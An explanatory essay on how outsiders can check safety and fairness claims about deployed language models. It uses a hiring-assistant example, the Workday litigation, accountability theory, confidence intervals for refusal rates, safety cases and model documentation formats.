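# Checking safety and fairness claims about deployed language models, and deciding who answers for them

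## Who makes claims about a language model, and who must answer for them

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce text. Companies build such models into search engines, customer service and hiring software, and make claims about them to buyers, regulators and the public. A *safety claim* is a statement that a model or product is safe enough, because it stays below some threshold of danger or has adequate safeguards. A *fairness claim* is a statement that a system treats groups of people equally well by a stated measure. Outsiders can rarely check either kind of claim, because companies choose what to publish and in what form, and few people without a stake in a product test it. When a product harms someone, it is hard to work out which company should answer for the harm, partly because so many companies helped make the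 product.

### From training data to user

An *AI supply chain* is the set of linked organisations and components, from the data to the finished product, that together produce a system's behaviour. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched news reports, press releases and company blogs for links between such organisations. They started from 36 large model providers and ended with about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data-labelling firms, investors and public bodies. Private deals don't appear in public documents, so the true network must be larger. It is also more complex than a chain. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a seller of models and the operator of a chatbot, and data from a model's users often go back into improving it.

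A *data provider* supplies, collects or labels the data that others use to train, adapt or test a model. A *developer* trains a model and offers it to others. A *deployer* uses the model in a product or in its own work. A *user* asks the product questions or is affected by its results. Someone checking a claim about a single product can ignore most of these distinctions.

In the case of a hiring assistant, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and tells customers that it is safe. A software vendor pays for access to the model, buys old CVs and the hiring decisions that followed, and trains the model further on them. The vendor sells the result as an assistant that ranks job applicants and answers their questions, and advertises it as fair. An employer buys the assistant, enters criteria for each job and sets a cut-off below which no recruiter reads the application. The vendor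 and the employer are both deployers, since the vendor builds the model into a product and the employer uses that product in its own work.

Control and knowledge are split among the vendor, the employer and the applicant much as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes for hiring systems in general.

| Actor | Controls | Usually cannot see |
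|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Which CVs and past decisions go into the collection | What the vendor's training makes of them |
| Developer | The original training, the built-in safeguards, the updates | The vendor's CV data, the employer's settings |
| Vendor | The further training, the ranking method | The developer's training data, how the ranking performs at each employer |
| Employer | Choice of product, job criteria, cut-off | How the ranking works inside |
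| Applicant | Their own CV and questions, whether to complain | Scores, criteria, sometimes the fact that software took part |

A *system prompt* is text that an organisation places ahead of the user's input to steer the model's answers. The developer, vendor and employer may each write one. Any of these prompts can change how the product behaves, but each organisation can see only its own, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out.

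Suppose an applicant once spent a year away from work with an illness, and the assistant ranks her below the cut-off. When she asks whether gaps in employment count against anyone, it falsely answers that they do not. Her low rank might come from the CV collection, if past recruiters turned down people with gaps, or from the vendor's further training or the employer's criteria. The false answer might come from the original model or from an instruction the vendor wrote. If she demands reasons, the vendor will have difficulty giving them. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a company building on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own, and has to assemble its explanation from whatever explanations the model's provider supplies. Both advertised claims might still be true, if the developer only meant that the model will not help anyone build a weapon and the vendor only compared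 men with women.

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening software from the vendor Workday and was rejected for all of them. He and three other named applicants are suing Workday. Strydom (2026) stressed in November, in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, that none of their discrimination claims had yet succeeded or failed on the evidence. In June, a judge let stand an allegation that the software screens people out on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at job qualifications. It also says it tests the tools rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but it does not specify the measure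 of fairness behind that claim.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or an audit office, but also a superior or a journalist. Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and his definition is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything people like about an institution.

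Bovens's definition needs two additions before it can be applied to language models. The first is a standard, which judgement presupposes but his list of elements does not include. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says that holding someone to account involves "formulating and applying normative standards" as well as establishing facts and applying sanctions. The second is a competent forum. *Transparent to whom* concludes that an algorithm cannot be held to account without a critical audience. An audience that cannot read a test report cannot be usefully critical. Full accountability therefore requires an actor, a standard, an account of the actor's conduct, a forum able to check that account, and possible consequences.

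In the hiring example, the vendor might be the actor. The standard could be a discrimination statute or a clause in the employer's contract. The account would be the vendor's test results and its explanation of how it built the ranking. A regulator or a court could be the forum, and so could the employer's purchasing department if it employed someone who understood the results. The consequences might be a lost contract, a fine, or bad publicity. A vendor that only publishes a web page about fairness has supplied something like an account, but no standard, forum, or consequences.

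Bovens holds that being held to account differs from providing information because sanctions are possible, even if no one ever imposes them. But the forum that judges need not be the body that acts on the judgment. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot stop it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, an independent tester of AI usually has no power over the developer, but a large customer or a regulator that reads the tester's findings may have plenty.

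Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, responsibility and legal liability. *Transparency* means that information is open to view. Bovens counts it only as a precondition for accountability, since open information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. *Responsibility* concerns whose task something was or who caused it. The seller of the CV collection may share responsibility for a skewed ranking without having to explain itself to anyone. *Legal liability* is a duty to compensate or repair that a court can enforce. A company can pay damages while explaining very little, and it may have to justify itself to an angry customer even if it has broken no law.

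Bovens was writing about European public bodies, whose officials often have a formal duty to report, whereas a software vendor may have no such duty. His definition also includes self-imposed obligations such as voluntary audits, which seems lenient because a company can stop the audits as soon as the results are unfavorable.

### The argument for comparable disclosure and testing

*Disclosure* is information about a model or system that a company gives to the public, a regulator, a customer or an auditor. The case for demanding more of it is that people need disclosure in a common form to compare companies' claims, and tests to have good reason to trust them. On this argument, without both, nobody can trace a failure to the conduct that caused it, and an organisation whose part in the failure stays hidden will not have to answer for it.

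*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives examples of how disclosures about language models differ. Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source, with 67% coming from a single web collection. For LLaMA 2, it disclosed only a "new mix" of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or say how it built the training set. The agency observed that readers of such documents cannot tell whether a company is hiding a missing detail or does not know it.

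Those models are long out of date, but the habit continues. A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined cards for models that anyone can download, and found that their safety sections often include warnings about possible harmful content but not how the developer tested for it or what went wrong in the tests. Popular models were no better documented. A model's usefulness to others explained less than 1% of the variation in how well its developer documented it, so customer demand does not seem to be fixing the problem.

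A common form would let people compare vendors' claims but not verify them. Two vendors can fill in the same boxes with equally wrong numbers, which is why tests are also necessary. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers make a universal claim on partial evidence when they call a model safe based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that consist mostly of common cases. An auditor who lacks the developer's prompts and test sets cannot find out whether the good results extend to rare cases, such as an applicant with an unusual career. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that vendors' claims to reduce bias in hiring seldom have independent evidence behind them. Such claims may still be true, but the employer cannot tell which ones are.

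Testing that stays inside the company does not help much here. Mobley and the other applicants asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests, and on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. The judge found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Strydom concludes that an employer that wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence, since the vendor may never disclose what it has.

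*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about the risks its suppliers have built in. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' components interact, and appear only in use. Disclosure addresses the secrecy, and testing can find risks that a supplier missed. But if each supplier discloses and tests only its own component, they will all miss the risks that come from interactions, so somebody also has to test the assembled product.

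The claim about tracing is slightly too strong, because courts can force some tracing after the event. In mid-2025, about two years after Mobley sued Workday, the court told the parties to agree on a timetable for producing a list of customers that had switched on certain AI features. But most rejected applicants never sue, and experts cited by Claims Journal suggest that many do not know an employer used AI on them.

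### Seeing and governing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, reject the assumption behind all of this, that better information leads to better control. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which would apply to the hiring assistant. Exposure works through shame, which some industries can tolerate. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. A company can also comply by printing out every record it holds, so that the damaging one is hidden among hundreds of reams of paper. Transparency also creates work for individuals. A rejected applicant would have to find the vendor's technical documents, understand them and decide what they meant for her.

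Even full access to a system may explain little. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could examine the whole design and still could not say exactly where the fault lay. A description of a system that keeps learning or changing will also soon be out of date. Ananny and Crawford would rather have people look across a system, at the organisations, data and habits that produce its effects, than inside any one part of it.

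The standard reply, that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, concedes most of the objection. In Bovens's terms, Ananny and Crawford describe accounts that reach no competent forum or carry no consequences, and the remedy is to supply the missing forum or consequences. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that an outsider's finding may lead nowhere simply because the company has no clear channel for receiving it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, look for consequences outside the law. Given standardised disclosures, an insurer could charge more for a risky system, a buyer could refuse it and an investor could stay away. Their evidence comes largely from other industries. For instance, owners of commercial property put on new roofs when premiums rose. Tomei and colleagues admit that insurers find opaque AI systems hard to assess, and they do not think markets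 alone can protect the public.

Ananny and Crawford call looking inside a system "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and they have a point. Someone with good records of who applied and whom the employer rejected could show that the assistant disadvantages people with gaps in their careers without seeing any of the model's code. But a company would still have to disclose those records. The argument that disclosure is necessary therefore holds for test results, settings and outcomes, but it is a much weaker case for publishing a model's internals.

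### From one firm to an ecosystem

In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) try to turn the practice of examining a whole system into a set of duties. They revise a framework they published with two colleagues in 2021, which centred on the company building an application. That focus was reasonable when such a company mostly processed its own data with well-understood methods. Today its product may depend on a model that another company revises without a published schedule and does not fully understand.

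The revised framework puts a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users at the centre. Around it are assessors, such as auditors and people who attack a system to find its faults, followed by market participants, including insurers, investors and employees, and then government. Groups further from the centre react more slowly and have less direct control. Each party in the supply chain answers for its own contribution and gives assurance to the next through documents, certificates and contracts. Monitoring continues after release because many harms appear only in use. Users also answer for their conduct. In hiring, this might apply to an applicant who hides text in a CV to raise its rank, but it offers little to an applicant whom the ranking has wronged.

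Percy and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the difference with an invented case. A public agency buys a system that scans public communications for security threats. Over time the agency drifts into monitoring the whole population, analysts discover prompts that make the model infer people's political affiliations, and some users get around the safeguards. An audit of any single firm would catch this late, if at all, because no firm sees both the model and how people use it. If duties were spread along the chain, the platform company might notice the unusual pattern of use, the developer might already have documented the model's tendency to infer sensitive traits, and the firm that assembled the system might notice that it was no longer being used for its agreed purpose. The case shows how the scheme could work but isn't evidence that any group of companies has made it work.

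Assurance passed from one supplier to the next can miss discrimination that arises when parts are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a program that reads CVs may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once a vendor joins it to a particular ranking method and cut-off. Every supplier could then vouch truthfully for its own part of a discriminatory product. To catch this, the framework has to rely on monitoring outcomes, which depends on conditions that Percy and d'Avila Garcez set out themselves: credible standard tests, information sharing between companies, aligned incentives, and institutions able to collect warning signs and act on them. Where these are missing, they expect schemes without legal force to become fragmented or performative, or to fall under the control of the dominant companies. They also think that risks to fundamental rights may need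 formal regulation in any case.

Warning signs are already hard to collect in hiring. Strydom reports that in July 2026 the court in the Workday case found that each employer's applicant data sit in a separate, password-protected account, which Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely. An employer can count its own rejections, but it would have difficulty seeing a pattern across different employers, like the one Mobley alleges.

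## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

Suppose the hiring vendor advertises that "our assistant is safe and unbiased". An auditor could read every record the vendor holds and still be unable to check this, because the vendor could answer any bad result by saying it meant another kind of safety or bias. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) argues that companies releasing AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, for as long as they are in use. A company can easily meet that duty if it can choose a claim that nothing could disprove.

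### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim specifies the exact system, the people and uses the claim covers, the harm, a threshold and the reason for it, the evidence, the remaining risk, and the conditions under which the claim no longer applies.

A product name is not enough to identify the system that was tested, because developers save many versions of a model during training. The version they test may also differ from the one they sell, for example because they switched off its filters for the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state which version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which surrounding components were present, and what uncertainty remains. For the hiring assistant, those components would include the vendor's ranking method,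 each company's system prompt and the employer's job criteria.

A good result in one setting may not hold in another. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a provider's evidence of general capability does not show whether the test conditions hold in a customer's workflow. For example, a vendor might have tested its CV-ranking tool on applications for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every CV. An employer that hires drivers and reads only the CVs ranked above a cut-off can't rely on that result.

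"Safe" also has to become a particular harm, such as misleading applicants or revealing one applicant's CV to another.

The threshold is probably the hardest part to justify. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy figure and says assessors should consider how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives would be. Navaie (2026) argues similarly in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence should be stronger where failures would be worse and harder to undo. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think AI safety can adopt such a number, because the field lacks the accident records and well-defined failures needed to calculate one.

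The company should set the threshold before the test, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires. Otherwise it can look at the result first and choose a threshold that the product passes.

Researchers seem better at admitting that some risk remains than at estimating how much. Navaie read ten papers on alignment (keeping AI systems' objectives compatible with human values) and found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. But a separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured or quantified statements of remaining risk. Both samples are small, and Navaie coded the ten papers alone.

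Finally, a claim needs to state when it stops applying. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI products with aircraft software, which stays fixed once certified. An outside developer may update the model beneath an AI product, so Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims, which hold only for a stated context and stated controls.

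### Descriptive and normative claims

"The model refused 94% of the test prompts" is a *descriptive* claim. It states only a measurement, which anyone with the model and the prompts can check by repeating the test. "The model is safe enough to release" is *normative*, because it includes a judgment that the measured level is good enough. Checking it also requires the threshold, the reason for that threshold, and grounds for thinking that the test resembles real use.

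Readers can't always tell from the wording which kind of claim a company is making, so Vishwarupe and colleagues look at how a research paper uses its numbers. They treat a claim as normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to support releasing a model, placing it above or below a danger threshold, or judging its safeguards adequate. A test score that supports no such conclusion falls outside their proposal. By the same rule, a vendor that prints "94% refusal rate" under the heading "Safety" in a sales brochure is making a normative claim.

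They distinguish five main types of safety claim and list what a checker would need for each. In the table, a *red team* is a group that attacks a system to find its faults, a *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, and a *reward model* is a program that scores a model's answers during training.

| Type | Example | Materials needed | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
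| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a standard set | Prompts, procedure for judging answers, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test procedure, the model before this training | Reward model, test procedure |
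| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and its reason, scope of the test set | Protocol, reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks, scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, testers from outside the company |

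Three of these examples are percentages that become normative only when someone uses them to justify a decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that disclosure is poorest for the claims with the most at stake, which they call an "evidential inversion". An ordinary image-recognition result tends to come with code and a fixed test set, while a conclusion that a model poses little risk to society may come with no traceable method. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on their own ratings, informed by published transparency indexes. They did not try to reproduce a sample of claims and count the failures.

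To remedy this, they want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require a *claim inventory*. Researchers would list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope, its uncertainties and the materials needed to evaluate it. They would also state whether the public, a confidential panel or no outsiders may see those materials. If no outsiders may see them, the claim can stay in the paper as context but cannot support a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold".

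Vishwarupe and colleagues give a sample inventory of three claims about an invented model, Frontier-7B. The first is that the model stayed below a threshold for help with weapons on 2,400 internal prompts, which a confidential panel would check. The second is that training changed the refusal rate on a public test set from 71% to 94%, and anyone could rerun that test. The third is that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents, which cannot justify a release. The second claim is worded inconsistently, since it says that training "reduces" the refusal rate but gives figures that show an increase.

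The proposal applies only to research papers about the most capable or dangerous models, so it would not cover claims on a hiring vendor's website. Developers might also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere, though Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of large laboratories, but it hardly applies to hiring-software vendors. An employer could still ask a vendor for the same list before signing a contract.

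### What a refusal rate of 94% leaves open

Suppose testers send a model 200 harmful prompts and it refuses 188 of them, or 94%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to report this uncertainty. The usual way is to give a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

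The Wilson method works well for rates close to 0% or 100%. If p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.94 and n = 200, the middle of the interval is 0.932 and the margin on either side is 0.034. The true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 96.5%, which means the model might answer between 3.5% and 10.2% of such prompts.

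The Wilson interval also gives a sensible answer when testers observe no cases. None of Navaie's ten papers cited independent verification of its central claim. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to 27.8%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that ten papers are enough to be certain.

Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to accept answers to at most 8% of harmful prompts. Under *R-BED*, a claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper end of the uncertainty range is at or below the threshold. Here the observed rate is 6%, but the upper end is 10.2%, so the claim is "unresolved", which does not mean safe. If the model had answered 48 of 800 prompts, also 6%, the range would be about 4.6% to 7.9% and the claim would be supported.

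Stricter limits on the failure rate take many more trials to check. For a limit of 10%, 29 trials without a failure are enough, because a system that failed 10% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29. By the same standard, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It requires the 200 prompts to be a random sample of the prompts that matter, which is unlikely if the testers wrote them all in an afternoon or took them from a public list that the developer had already used in training. It also counts every prompt equally, although the 12 that the model answered might be the most dangerous in the set. For this reason, Navaie considers the failures more informative than the score. The score also doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score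 100%.

The score also depends on who judges whether a response is a refusal, and testers often use another language model for this. In the Frontier-7B example, the judging model disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a calibration sample. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 16 of the 200 verdicts, more than the 12 recorded failures.

A claim should also state which version of the model was tested. The Frontier-7B testers relaxed the model's refusals and disabled its other safeguards to look for dangerous abilities. That is a reasonable method, but a customer could learn little about the finished product from a refusal rate measured on that version. Likewise, the hiring vendor can't simply repeat the developer's 94%, because the vendor's further training and system prompt may have changed how the model responds.

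### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues describe its elements as a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

For instance, the vendor might claim that its assistant rarely misleads applicants about how the employer ranks them, and cite a test in which nearly all the answers were correct. The vendor would have to explain why the test questions resemble those applicants ask, why the judges could recognise a false answer, and why the result still applies after the employer changes its criteria. A critic could then challenge a specific step, perhaps by showing that the vendor left out questions about illness.

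According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as car making and healthcare later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to apply safety cases to the most capable AI models, and it recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share them.

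OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in the autumn of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its precautions into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the review covers its safeguards as well as the model itself, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold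 the model.

This is a stronger commitment than publishing test scores, because a failed argument is supposed to have consequences. But most of the people who judge the argument are OpenAI's own. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, but testing a model is different from deciding whether the whole argument succeeds.

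Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for AI uses the name without following the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used it to justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that a lack of crashes in testing would not be enough. They also found a published template that offered evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument for how the evidence supported it. A safety case done badly becomes "paper safety", a document used to justify what the company had already decided to do.

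Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. OpenAI's September guidelines apply during training, which partly addresses the complaint about timing.

### Rewriting the vendor's claim

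In this invented example, the vendor could replace "our assistant is safe and unbiased" with three narrower claims about release 4.2 of the assistant, running on a named version of the developer's model. The claims apply when one employer uses the assistant to fill customer service jobs and the employer's recruiters read only the top 30% of applications.

1. When applicants ask in English how the employer ranks them, at most 2% of the assistant's answers are false. Two people from outside the vendor compare 1,000 answers to real questions with the actual ranking rules.
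2. Among applicants who meet the advertised minimum requirements, the percentages of women and men who reach a recruiter differ by no more than three points. The evidence is the employer's records for the past six months.
3. Adding a one-year career gap to a CV that would have reached a recruiter pushes it below the cut-off in at most 1% of cases. The vendor tests this on 2,000 pairs of CVs that are otherwise identical.

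Each threshold needs a reason. The vendor might choose 2% because the employer's recruiters gave false answers at about that rate. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons provide weak support, since nobody may ever have certified the old way of working as safe. For career gaps, the vendor could argue that a past gap has no bearing on customer service work, so the limit should allow only for small random variations in the scores. The three-point limit is easier to dispute, because the same records could produce a different result under another measure of fairness.

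The vendor should also apply each limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. For the claim about false answers, the 2% limit would then allow at most 11 false answers in the 1,000, rather than 20.

All three claims would lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer updated the model, the vendor retrained the assistant, or the employer changed its criteria or cut-off. They don't cover other languages, other jobs or other groups, such as older applicants. They also wouldn't settle an individual complaint. The applicant who asked about her year of illness and got a false answer might be among the 2% that the claim allows for, in which case the claim would still be true.

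The vendor could test the answers without the employer, but whether the claims about women and men and about career gaps hold depends on where the employer sets its cut-off. The vendor can vouch only for the settings it tested, and an employer that chooses different settings needs to run the tests again.

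## Documentation formats and how fully developers complete them

An employer that wants to rely on the hiring vendor's three claims needs to know how the vendor tested them, on what data and with which model. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording this information. Laws now require some disclosures, but using the forms is mostly voluntary, and developers that use them often leave large parts blank.

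### Forms for data, models and services

Two of the earliest forms describe data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the *data statement* in 2018 for collections of text or speech. It records whose language the collection contains, who labelled it, and why the compilers chose it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, for datasets of any kind, in a paper first circulated in 2018 and published in final form in 2021. A datasheet covers why and how people made the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The company that sold old CVs to the hiring vendor could use a data statement to describe the applicants and a datasheet to explain which employers' decisions it had collected. Neither form would show the employer how a model trained on those CVs behaves.

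In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which was meant to describe the data behind a model and, ideally, break down the test results by groups of people. In the same year, IBM researchers published a proposal for *FactSheets*, in which a supplier describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models. A FactSheet has fields for how the service fits into a customer's work, how the supplier monitors the service and how long it keeps usage data. Of the older forms, the FactSheet is probably the best match for the hiring assistant, which combines a developer's model with the vendor's own ranking method.

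*EvalCards* explains why these older forms are not enough for today's language models. The original guidance for model cards doesn't tell developers to state, for each ability they tested, which benchmark they used, how they prompted the model and how they calculated the score, and it has no dedicated section for safety tests. Many of the fields in FactSheets make sense only for a particular product, so a developer that tests a general-purpose model outside any product can't fill them in.

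### Forms for tests

More recent proposals concentrate on the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat, how the testers built and scored the test, how they tried to get the model's best performance, the results, how humans did on the same questions, and what the developer concluded. Under some of the more unusual criteria, a developer should say what result would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

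STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test. It does not cover red-team attacks or experiments on whether people do better with a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

In November 2025, *EvalCards* proposed a short form that summarizes one model's results. It lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, and gives the benchmark, scoring method and prompting method behind each score. It has a separate section for outside risk assessments, and the proposal also calls for a clear procedure for challenging the results. Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from what developers had already published. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has eleven test results, six of them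 without a scoring method. The sections for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. A reader of an ordinary model card might not notice that this information was missing. The sample cards themselves have no column for the number of test questions or the margin of error.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, describes software that assembles records from existing databases, so nobody has to complete another form. The software traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a report might credit the model GPT-5 with 0.994 on "MATH", a set of mathematics problems. The software shows that this is the accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the set, as reported by one organisation. It also flags missing test settings, thin documentation, results that come from a single source, and scores that may not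 be comparable. Non-specialists see these warnings in plain language. The software can't show unpublished tests, so the hiring vendor's private tests would not appear.

| Format | What it describes | Most useful for | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A collection of text or speech | Checking whose language the data represent | How a trained model behaves |
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Deciding whether to buy or reuse data | How a trained model behaves |
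| Model card | A trained model | Choosing a model to build on | Exact test conditions, a section for safety tests |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | Buying a finished product | Separate evidence about the underlying model |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmark tests | Reviewing a claim about a dangerous ability | Other kinds of test, the quality of the test |
| EvalCard | One model's results on many benchmarks | Comparing models quickly | Number of questions, margin of error |
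| Evaluation Card | Published results from many sources | Tracing a score and finding conflicting ones | Unpublished tests |

An employer considering the hiring assistant would therefore want a FactSheet from the vendor, the developer's model card, and a record of each test with about as much detail as STREAM requires.

### How much developers fill in

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to identify which sections developers had completed. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental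 impact. A keyword search can miss a section with an unusual heading, and it doesn't measure the quality of a section.

The 100 most downloaded models had fuller cards, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one researcher wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that the researchers left alone. A basic card therefore takes little time to write and may attract users, though 40 minutes is not enough to run new tests.

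A smaller study suggests that developers still document some subjects much better than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 model cards on Hugging Face described the model's architecture and the measures used to evaluate it, but only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how well people can understand the reasons for a model's outputs.

The largest developers publish much longer reports, but these also have gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) rated the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. For most tests, two of them rated the reporting independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also let the companies comment. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria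 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report. None gave an example of a test question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned the conclusion. Each report did, however, include details that the others lacked. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, for instance, but only Google gave a margin of error, and it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included.

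Such omissions can change how a reader understands a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

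These models are long out of date, and the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so they did not break any promise to follow it. Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. But they chose these companies because their reports were unusually detailed, so the average report was probably worse.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who ran their software on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the maximum length of an answer or the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of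 the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

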